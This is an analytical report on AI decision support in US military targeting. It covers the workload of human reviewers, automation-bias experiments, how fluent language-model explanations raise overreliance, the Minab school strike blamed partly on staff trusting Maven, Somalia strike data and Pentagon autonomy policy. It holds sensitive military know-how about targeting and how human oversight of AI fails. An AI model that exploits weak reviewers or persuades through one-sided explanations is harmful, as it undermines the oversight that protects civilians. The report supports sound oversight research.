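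Warning aircrews about threats is a better use of speed. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the US Air Force's special operations command, told senators that people needed 20 to 30 minutes to move top-secret intelligence about Iranian threats into a cockpit. AI tools did it in two or three seconds, according to Seck (2026) in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*. A jet flying at 800 km/h covers 270 to 400 km in 20 to 30 minutes, but less than 700 metres in three seconds. Conley said his data showed that the tool had saved many aircraft, though he gave no number. Moving the intelligence seems to have accounted for almost the whole delay, so speeding up that step shortened the whole process. A false warning usually just causes a detour, but a mistake in lowering the intelligence's classification could expose a secret source.

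Dynamic targeting falls between missile defence and deliberate planning. Of the 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, about 4,000 appeared after aircraft were in the air, according to a Joint Base San Antonio account of Caine's figures. A missile launcher might come out of a tunnel, fire and be back inside after 40 minutes. A force that needs an hour to respond will be too late to hit it, one that needs 30 minutes can hit it, and one that needs 10 may do so before it fires. Saving the same amount of time makes almost no difference against a factory, because a factory does not move.

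The checks are also most at risk here, because identification has to fit into the same 40 minutes. AI can help if it speeds up the search and leaves identification to the staff. If software finds the launcher in 1 minute instead of 20, the staff has 19 more minutes to check that it is not a fuel truck.

The AI that saves time in these urgent cases is mostly small and specialised. Missile defence needs programs that sort radar tracks and assign interceptors in seconds. Dynamic targeting benefits most from computer vision that finds the launcher and a planning algorithm that ranks the aircraft within reach. Language models save the most time on reading reports and drafting orders. A staff usually has hours or days for this work, so it can use the time saved to check the target again.

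## Human oversight and human-machine teaming

The time that software saves is useful for checking targets only if reviewers can catch the software's mistakes. Formal approval requires a person to accept or reject each recommendation, but oversight is effective only if that person would probably reject a wrong one. To do that, the reviewer needs enough time, information that did not come from the machine, the competence to disagree with the machine, and the power to stop the strike.

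### A reviewer who sees only the machine's evidence

Suppose a reviewer's screen shows a vehicle in a yellow box, the label "launcher", a confidence score of 0.93 and a language model's explanation of the label. The reviewer has half an hour, ten years' experience and the authority to refuse. They can reject a label that plainly does not fit the picture, or an explanation that contradicts itself. But if the software left out a report of fuel deliveries at that spot, the reviewer has no way to notice the omission, even with more time to study the same screen.

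A made-up example shows how little this kind of approval can add. Suppose a person must approve every strike, 90 percent of recommendations are right, and the reviewer approves 99 percent of the right ones and 95 percent of the wrong ones. An approved target then has a 90.4 percent chance of being right, barely above the original 90 percent. If the reviewer, still approving every strike, could check a second source and so approved only 20 percent of the wrong recommendations, that chance would rise to 97.8 percent.

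A bipartisan House bill from July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI for five years, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) supports the bill's aim but warns that control "cannot be reduced to who clicks last". A non-AI source can also share the software's mistake, for example if both rely on the same outdated record.

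Reviewers also need a practical way to stop a strike. If approving takes one click but refusing takes a written explanation and a call to a superior, a tired reviewer will probably let doubtful cases through.

### How many reviewers?

The number of reviewers who must be at work at any moment is the number of targets per day, times the minutes spent on each, divided by the 1,440 minutes in a day. At 30 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets a day takes 500 hours, which requires about 21 reviewers on duty at all times. Checking 5,000 targets, the number Project Maven says it can handle in a day, requires about 104.

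| Time per target | Reviewers at work, 1,000 targets a day | Reviewers at work, 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 minutes | 3.5 | 17 |
| 30 minutes | 21 | 104 |
| 2 hours | 83 | 417 |

The top row uses the review time that +972 Magazine reported for Lavender, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says that reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

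If each check took 30 minutes, checking 1,000 targets a day would require 63 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks, and checking 5,000 would require 313. Targets also arrive unevenly. If half of the 1,000 arrived within two hours, 125 reviewers would have to be working during that time, or some targets would have to wait.

A large military can staff these numbers. One had more than 2,000 people in a single targeting cell in 2003. At the Iran campaign's average of about 340 strikes a day, 30-minute checks would occupy only about seven reviewers at a time. So a shortage of time for checking is partly the result of staffing choices, except when targets disappear within minutes. Finding enough people qualified to dispute the software's output may be harder.

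Proposed legal minimums for human oversight vary in what they would achieve. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) suggests giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system makes a lethal attack. At that pace, one person could approve 5,000 attacks in seven hours. Five seconds might be enough to call off a drone whose target someone has already examined, but it is too short to check whether the target was labelled correctly. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the same advocacy group asks that operators have enough time and information to exercise genuine judgement, which is closer to effective oversight.

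### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Even people with enough time can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on the machine's wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a mislabelled fuel truck. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when nobody looks at a launcher that the detector missed.

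Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more such errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This is plausible, because people who use an accurate system get little practice in catching its mistakes. A reviewer who spends half an hour on each target handles 16 in an eight-hour shift. If 1 percent of the recommendations are wrong, the reviewer sees a wrong one about once every six shifts and could correctly approve everything on most days.

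The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own incorrect identification.

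### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003, in the classic case of too much trust in automation. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and friend-or-foe systems. The units' established practice was to default to the automated settings.

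The crews were in much the same position as the reviewer who sees only the machine's evidence. According to Kane and Chaudhry, working in a largely automatic mode had accustomed operators to trusting the system unconditionally. They also had no way to question it, so their power to stop a launch was of little use. An operator who believes a missile is on its way has very little time to look for other information.

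The two cases call for different remedies. On the Vincennes, the correct information was available, and a crew that trusted the machine more might not have shot down the airliner. More scepticism would have helped the Patriot crews only if they had also had another source to check. Without one, a sceptical operator could only guess, and a wrong guess might have let a real missile through.

### An experiment with 9,000 adults

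Horowitz and Kahn tested for automation bias in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, because accidents cannot show how common it is. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

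The participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that when the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI switched 20 percent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 percent and those with the most 16 percent. This may be because a little knowledge gives people confidence in AI before they learn its limits.

The study, published in a journal in 2024, mainly measured how much people relied on advice. Half of the advice was correct, so switching was often the right choice. The effects were also small. For example, telling people that the AI had been extensively tested raised the switching rate by less than 2 percentage points.

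### West Point cadets

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who had been to university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to verify the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group.

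Those percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time (uncertainty range 4 to 12 percent) and the public about 18 percent (15 to 21 percent), after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, but the description made almost no difference to the public.

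Kahn and colleagues report much higher rates of algorithm aversion, with cadets rejecting correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures probably exaggerate people's distrust. The cadet rate is based on 516 trials, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which would be about 519 if 236 cadets did five easier rounds each and received advice in 44 percent of them. The 516 trials therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, and kept that answer after the AI confirmed it, would count as having rejected its advice. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

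The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is better established, but its cause is uncertain. It might come from military training, West Point's courses on AI, or people becoming far more familiar with AI in the three years between the two surveys. The cadets were also volunteers, they were not experienced analysts, and their wrong answers in the 12-minute survey harmed nobody.

Officers can adjust their trust to a system's record only if they are given that record, and even well-trained users cannot know how much to trust a function that has not been tested. The last public accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024. According to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, one Anthropic official's chief worry was that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists.

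### Fluent explanations

Unlike the adviser in the aircraft experiments, which gave only an answer, a language model can also produce arguments for its answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that fluent, persuasive text increases automation bias. The experimental evidence is more mixed, and none of it comes from military targeting.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found the clearest harm. When a model was wrong and raters saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning, their odds of labelling an item correctly fell by more than half. A rater who would be right 70 percent of the time unaided would be right about 52 percent of the time in that situation. Accuracy did not fall significantly when raters saw only the verdict or no verdict. A wrong verdict seems to do the most harm when it comes with a one-sided argument, which is what the reviewer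 of the supposed launcher would see.

In an experiment with 308 people who answered difficult factual questions, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that cited sources reduced reliance on a language model's wrong answers. Explanations increased reliance on correct answers more than sources did, but did not give the same protection against wrong ones. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and repeat offending with an AI's help, and adding a language model's written analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the AI.

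Having another language model do the review does not remove the problem. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) had two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, judge predictions, some of which were unreliable because they concerned unfamiliar kinds of data. The models flagged 30 percent of the unreliable predictions when shown no written explanation, but only 15 percent when shown one. GPT-4o flagged almost nothing either way, and both models have successors, so the size of the effect may not hold for current models.

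A fluent explanation probably makes automation bias worse when the answer is wrong and the reader has no other information. An interface that shows the underlying reports, including any that cast doubt on the target, should be safer than one that shows a well-argued paragraph.

### Does using AI erode skill?

Analysts could also lose the skill they need to disagree with an AI system as they use it. One who has spent two years approving its labels, for example, has had little practice identifying vehicles from scratch. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* lists de-skilling, along with automation bias and confirmation bias, among the reasons human control can fail in practice.

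The evidence that people behave differently while using AI is stronger than the evidence that they lose skills lastingly. Washington Technology describes research from the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". In a Princeton study, conversations with a popular chatbot made people more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. Both findings are worrying for a targeting staff, but people might be as careful as usual again as soon as they work without the software.

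A test for lasting loss of skill would measure analysts' unaided performance before and after months of using the tool, and compare the results with those of colleagues who never had it. Washington Technology found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors the effects of AI on its users. A former senior military official suggested that the pace of deployment might be the reason. Without such tests, a commander could not tell whether reviewers rejected few targets because the software was good or because they had stopped checking.

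### Three ways to divide the work

In the most common arrangement, a person approves actions that the machine proposes. Its main advantages are speed and coverage. In *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) describes the Air Force's DASH-1 experiment, in which software that suggested actions greatly sped up the decisions of US and Canadian air battle managers. But Henley does not report how many of the wrong suggestions the battle managers caught. The tools seemed to make them more confident in their decisions, but trusting the tools too much would also have that effect.

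An analyst can also nominate a target first and have the software look for evidence against it. The aircraft experiments come close to this arrangement, because participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice. The cadets' 8 percent is therefore evidence for having people judge first. That result may not apply to Maven, where the machine's label comes first and the analyst has no earlier answer to defend. The weakness of having people judge first is that they may ignore good criticism, as the Vincennes crew did. It also saves less time, because somebody has to find the target without the software's help.

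In a third arrangement, the person and the machine classify each object separately, and any disagreement goes to a closer check. Suppose each misclassifies 100 of 1,000 vehicles. If their errors are independent, they disagree about 180 vehicles and are both wrong about only 10. If the person also misclassifies half of the vehicles that the machine gets wrong, they disagree about 100 and are both wrong about 50. The benefit therefore depends on giving them different evidence, such as radar for one and video for the other.

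The evidence for having people judge separately from the model is mostly indirect. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, raters did not do significantly worse when they saw no verdict from the model. Kahn and colleagues also cite research which found that the best designs against automation bias make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Separate judgement takes more labour because the person has to examine every case in full.

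No published trial compares all three arrangements on the same targets, but a staff can combine their strengths. A detector could show an analyst where to look in the imagery but hide its label and score until the analyst had recorded a judgement. The staff would keep the machine's wide coverage and could take a second look wherever the analyst and the machine disagreed. When a missile is in flight, there is no time for this, and an operator can do little more than veto the machine's proposal.

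### The hearing of September 2026

Congress took up the dispute over approval and control on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The five witnesses listed in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026) came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon.

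One of the witnesses was from Human Rights Watch. Its briefing for UN talks three months earlier, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), says that the speed and scale of operations must stay within users' mental capacity, so that decisions do not become automated in practice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, similarly reject the presumption that such software preserves human judgement merely because it influences the use of force without carrying it out.

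The military's answer is that people make every final decision, as its leaders had said months before the hearing. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. Admiral Brad Cooper had said the same in March about decisions to shoot. In that statement, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote, he added that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or even days "into seconds".

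Some retired commanders also see final human authority as the main safeguard. Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. The distinction matters because a commander, unlike a weapon acting alone, answers for a strike and so has reasons to refuse a bad target. The cadet experiment also suggests that future officers don't simply do what an algorithm recommends.

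But Hegseth's and Cooper's statements do not contradict the witnesses, who were asking whether a person's approval amounts to control. To answer that, the Pentagon would have to publish how long reviews take, what information reviewers see and how often they reject a recommendation. It could also add known false targets to the queue during exercises and count how many the reviewers catch. Kane and Chaudhry recommend experiments that measure operators' scrutiny at the speed of real operations.

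Congress, too, may not know whether a person always approves strikes. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said he did not have a detailed enough view to know. "I'm not looking for detail like that," he said.

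## Errors that accuracy scores do not measure

A careful reviewer can still approve the wrong target if every source on the screen is based on the same outdated record. Accuracy scores, such as Maven's 60 percent in the Army's tests, do not measure such mistakes. If a detector labels a school "building", testers count the label as correct, and a missile that then hits the school's exact coordinates also counts as accurate.

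### Where an error can enter

An error can enter a strike at five points, and a test of the model reliably finds only one kind.

| Where the error enters | Example | Would a test of the model reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Cloud hides part of a vehicle from the camera | Only if the test images had the same fault |
| Model | A detector labels a fuel truck as a launcher | Yes |
| Database | A record lists a school as a naval building | No |
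| Handover between systems | A correction stays in one system and never reaches the planners' system | No |
| Human review | Staff dismiss a warning that a record is old | No |

According to Shabibi, during the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, so it outperformed them by the usual measure of accuracy. If the injured farm worker's account is right, the error came afterwards, in judging who was in the vehicle. The Pentagon never released the results of its second review of the case.

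If sensors, models, databases and handovers each introduce an error for 2 percent of targets, independently of one another, then 7.8 percent of targets have at least one error. A test of the model alone would still report 98 percent accuracy. A perfect model would reduce the share of targets with errors only to 5.9 percent, while a human review that caught half of all errors, whatever their source, would reduce it to 3.9 percent. Review can therefore prevent more errors than a better model, if the reviewers have independent sources of information.

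### The strike on the school in Minab

The deadliest known targeting error of the Iran war destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base less than 100 yards away. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall was built between the two between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US reporting, notes that commercial images from 2018 show brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. The building's conversion into a school was therefore probably complete by about 2017. The school also had a website and was active on social media.

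In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital tool. That tool had no link to MIDB, the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both, had given Iran's navy lower priority than Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, according to The New York Times (2026).

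Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), citing the Times, reports that officers at US Central Command then used the agency's old data to create the coordinates for the strike. In the weeks before the war, staff reportedly added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* says it is unclear whether the school was one of those additions, because officials had also been developing targets in Iran for years.

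Several checks could still have exposed the mistake. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". The sources said this contributed directly to the strike. The military can also check the intelligence behind a target through an optional procedure called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it here.

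Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site either. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's September investigation linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Their absence mattered because an ordinary collateral damage estimate, which covers civilians near a target, would probably not have helped. If the record lists the target itself as military, the estimate may omit the children inside.

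Bloomberg reported that Maven Smart System, using the old record, listed the site among its recommended targets for the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted these recommendations too much. According to 凤凰网, some had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on a target. The software had also cut the work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, which left staff less time to notice the problem.

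Before midday on 28 February, two cruise missiles hit the school while children were in class. The late additions to the target lists and the pressure to be ready in time are the better explanations for why nobody had checked this target. The pace of the first day does not explain it, because the building could not move and planning had begun months earlier.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175, the figure Iranian authorities gave in March. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's count of 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead in September, 123 of them children. A separate UN letter in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, but did not present this as a final count. The mission's figure is the best available because it is the most recent and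 comes from neither government.

### What the inquiry reportedly found

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so accounts of its findings rest mostly on anonymous officials. Reuters reported on 5 March that US forces were probably responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump initially blamed Iran. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

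The Minab school report had been nearly finished for months by October, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Senior officials planned to hold it until after the 3 November elections.

In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. The Decoder wrote that Claude "suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one", which readers could easily take to include the school. But the New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets, though it works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Investigators considered whether AI was to blame. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that officials told the Times the error was "unlikely to have been the result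 of new technology" and called it human error.

By September, officials involved in the review were listing excessive reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, names only AI. The March and September accounts are compatible because the false entry was in the database years before the war, Maven passed it on, and some staff wrongly assumed that Maven would have caught it. The reported findings concern Maven as a platform and do not trace the target to a language model.

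A chatbot with access only to the same database would probably have repeated the old entry, but one that could also search the 2019 note or the school's website might have exposed the discrepancy.

Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. That is reasonable for the data, which the government maintains. But the reply does not explain why staff believed that Maven performed a check it did not perform, or whether the company's training or the screen itself encouraged that belief. This is harder to judge because CNN's account leaves unclear whether the alerts that officials ignored were in Maven or in a different program, and so whether staff dismissed a warning or never received one.

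Two people with long experience of targeting blame the command more than the software. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 qualified people were hard to find. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that old imagery is common in operations and that the first intelligence on a target is "just the start". On this view, the old image was an ordinary problem, and the failure was in the work that should have followed.

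### Checks on old intelligence

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also use more open-source material on civilian activity and have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

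A hypothetical example shows what such a check can add. Suppose that 1 percent of military buildings pass into civilian use each year, and that a staff has 1,000 such buildings on its target list with records that are seven years old, the reported age of the images used for Minab. About 68 of the buildings would have changed use, compared with 10 if the records were one year old.

| Check on the 1,000 targets | Records flagged | Changed buildings found | Changed buildings missed |
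|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| Alert based only on the record's age | 1,000 | 68, if staff check every record | 0, if staff check every record |
| AI check that finds 80% of changes and wrongly flags 5% of other buildings | 101 | 54 | 14 |

An alert based only on age would be a false alarm 93 percent of the time, and people under pressure soon learn to dismiss such alerts. That may be part of what happened before Minab. With the AI check, more than half of the flags would be correct, and examining all 101 for half an hour each would take about 50 hours instead of 500. These figures assume that the change left a trace the software could find. A clinic with no website, in a building that looks the same from above, would probably be among the 14 that the check misses.

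Some targeting experts favour automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, with any anomaly referred to a person. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*) that AI could improve militaries' record on civilian casualties, provided that humans remain accountable.

Maven still cannot correct the official databases by itself. If an analyst drops a school from one target list and nobody changes the database, the next staff to use it will start from the same false entry. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the official one, and that will remain a problem however well the new check works. No one has published how many outdated records the changes have caught.

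### US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

One bad strike is not enough to tell whether AI makes such errors more or less common. Airwars, which has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, tried to find out by comparing the two years before Maven's computer vision arrived there in December 2017 with the two years after. Shabibi published the study in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures needed to calculate deaths per strike.

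| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike. That higher toll is uncertain because few strikes harmed civilians. The share that did rose from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

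US policy changed at almost the same time as the technology. In 2017 Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without new software.

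Poor intelligence on the ground is another possible cause. A senior Somali security official said in The Nation's *Death From Above* that there was "not enough intelligence to justify kinetic strikes".

The arrival of the software is also a poor measure of its use. Special operators in Somalia at first disconnected the algorithms, so some strikes in the later period may have had no help from Maven. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so researchers cannot compare strikes that used Maven with others carried out in the same months under the same rules. That comparison would be the most direct way to separate the effect of the software from that of the policy.

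The study therefore cannot show that Maven caused the additional deaths, and Shabibi does not say that it did. Strikes would be expected to rise with software meant to find more targets faster, but also with looser rules. The data do not show that Maven was harmless or useless either. Without it, even more civilians might have died under looser rules. The study's firmest result is that the public record contains no sign of the reduction in harm that Maven's supporters promised. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the technology was critical to protecting civilians, but the published reply gives no figures.

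### What would give a true error rate

Minab was one wrong target among roughly 1,000 on the first day, so the error rate was at least about 0.1 percent, and other targets may also have been wrong. To calculate the true rate, investigators would need to know which strikes used AI and how, what the staff believed each target was, and what was really there.

The records should also show the age of the intelligence, any alerts, the time each reviewer spent, and the targets that reviewers rejected. The rejected targets matter because a system that proposes many wrong targets can look accurate if reviewers catch most of them. Investigators should count a strike on the wrong building separately from one that hit a lawful target but killed more civilians than expected, since the remedies differ.

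The commands that carry out the strikes hold most of these data, but they may not have recorded whether AI was involved. In February 2024 a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Weeks later a senior US official said that AI had helped identify targets in that series of strikes. Central Command has said that it "did not know" whether AI was used, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), but a spokesperson told Airwars there was no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting. If the command cannot tell whether AI was used even after an internal investigation, nobody can calculate an error rate for AI-supported strikes from its files.

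Official counts of civilian deaths are too low to measure the errors that accuracy scores miss. For Somalia since 2007, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths, while US forces confirm five. An error rate based on the official number would be 18 to 33 times lower than one based on Airwars' estimate. According to The Intercept (2019), US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations in 2018, considered two credible, and may have been counting all men of military age as combatants. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

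Outside groups can often find out who died, but not what the staff believed or what the software recommended. Their access is also limited. An internet shutdown kept Amnesty International from speaking to witnesses for its investigation of Minab, so it worked from 28 videos, 30 photographs and three interviews with people outside Iran. Airwars' numbers also depend on how much evidence it requires. The minimum of 104 deaths in the four years of the Maven study is higher than the low end of Airwars' estimate for the whole campaign, so the study probably includes incidents with weaker evidence.

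Congress can force some disclosure. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a report, required by Congress, in which the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians.

Inspectors with access to the classified files could get a useful estimate of the error rate without investigating every strike. They could draw 300 of the 13,000 Iranian targets at random and establish what each one was. If six were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 2 percent, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 4.3 percent, or roughly 100 to 560 wrong targets in the whole campaign. Comparing the error rate for targets that Maven recommended with the rate for targets that staff found in other ways would take a larger sample. Inspectors could publish both results without naming any targets.

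## Doctrine and legal rules

The school in Minab was a protected building, regardless of what software had put it on a target list. The law of armed conflict applies to every attack and to the people who plan it, however they found the target. Pentagon policy, by contrast, is strict about weapons that choose their own targets and much looser about software that recommends targets to a person.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

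The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons and also semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Developers must design both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Pentagon directive's requirement for "appropriate" human judgement does not mean that a person must approve every attack, though people often read it that way. A commander who sets a drone's target type, search area and time limit may have exercised enough judgement, depending on the circumstances. The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for copying the phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it. US officials defend the flexibility, arguing that no single level of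 control suits both a missile interceptor and a drone that hunts tanks. The think tank CNAS (2023) calls the phrase a centrepiece of the US position in UN talks, so dropping it would have been a major change.

The armed services must also test each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or seek the operator's input. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before troops receive it. If developers substantially change its algorithms, targets or operating environment, they need both approvals again.

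| System | Does the 2023 directive apply? | Must the senior officials approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself | Yes | Yes, twice |
| Ship's defences that shoot down incoming missiles while an operator supervises | Yes | No |
| Drone that homes in on a truck the pilot selected | Yes | No |
| Unarmed reconnaissance drone | No | No |
| Software that recommends targets to a staff | No, unless it counts as part of a weapon system | No |

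In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum also calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command. The update may not change much. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 without imposing major new limits.

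### Software that ranks targets

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so Maven Smart System falls largely outside it. The Pentagon's broader 2020 ethical principles for AI hold personnel responsible for the AI they use and require each capability to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses. That rule is hard to apply when an analyst keeps asking a language model new kinds of questions. The principles also have no approval procedure like the one for autonomous weapons.

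Suppose a platform ranks 600 targets an hour, and ten officers divide them up, which gives them a minute per target. They approve nearly all of them, and missiles fly to the approved coordinates. The platform's software has in effect chosen hundreds of targets, but the directive doesn't require senior approval for it, while a drone that searches a road for one launcher needs that approval twice.

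One defense of the rule is that each officer can refuse a target and is answerable for accepting it, but this matters only if the review is effective.

Lawyers could also treat the platform and the launcher as one weapon system. Delaporte quotes an account of Maven sending firing orders to a rocket launcher in tests in 2020 and generating artillery missions through the Army's own software by 2023. On this reading, the directive's rules on testing and controls would apply. The senior officials would still have no role, because an officer formally selects each target, even if only with a single click and little thought. The combination would become an autonomous weapon, and require senior review, only if somebody removed that approval step.

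### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

The law of armed conflict imposes three main duties on anyone who plans or orders an attack.

**Distinction** means attacking only fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The Minab building probably met this test when it belonged to a naval base, and stopped meeting it when it became a school.

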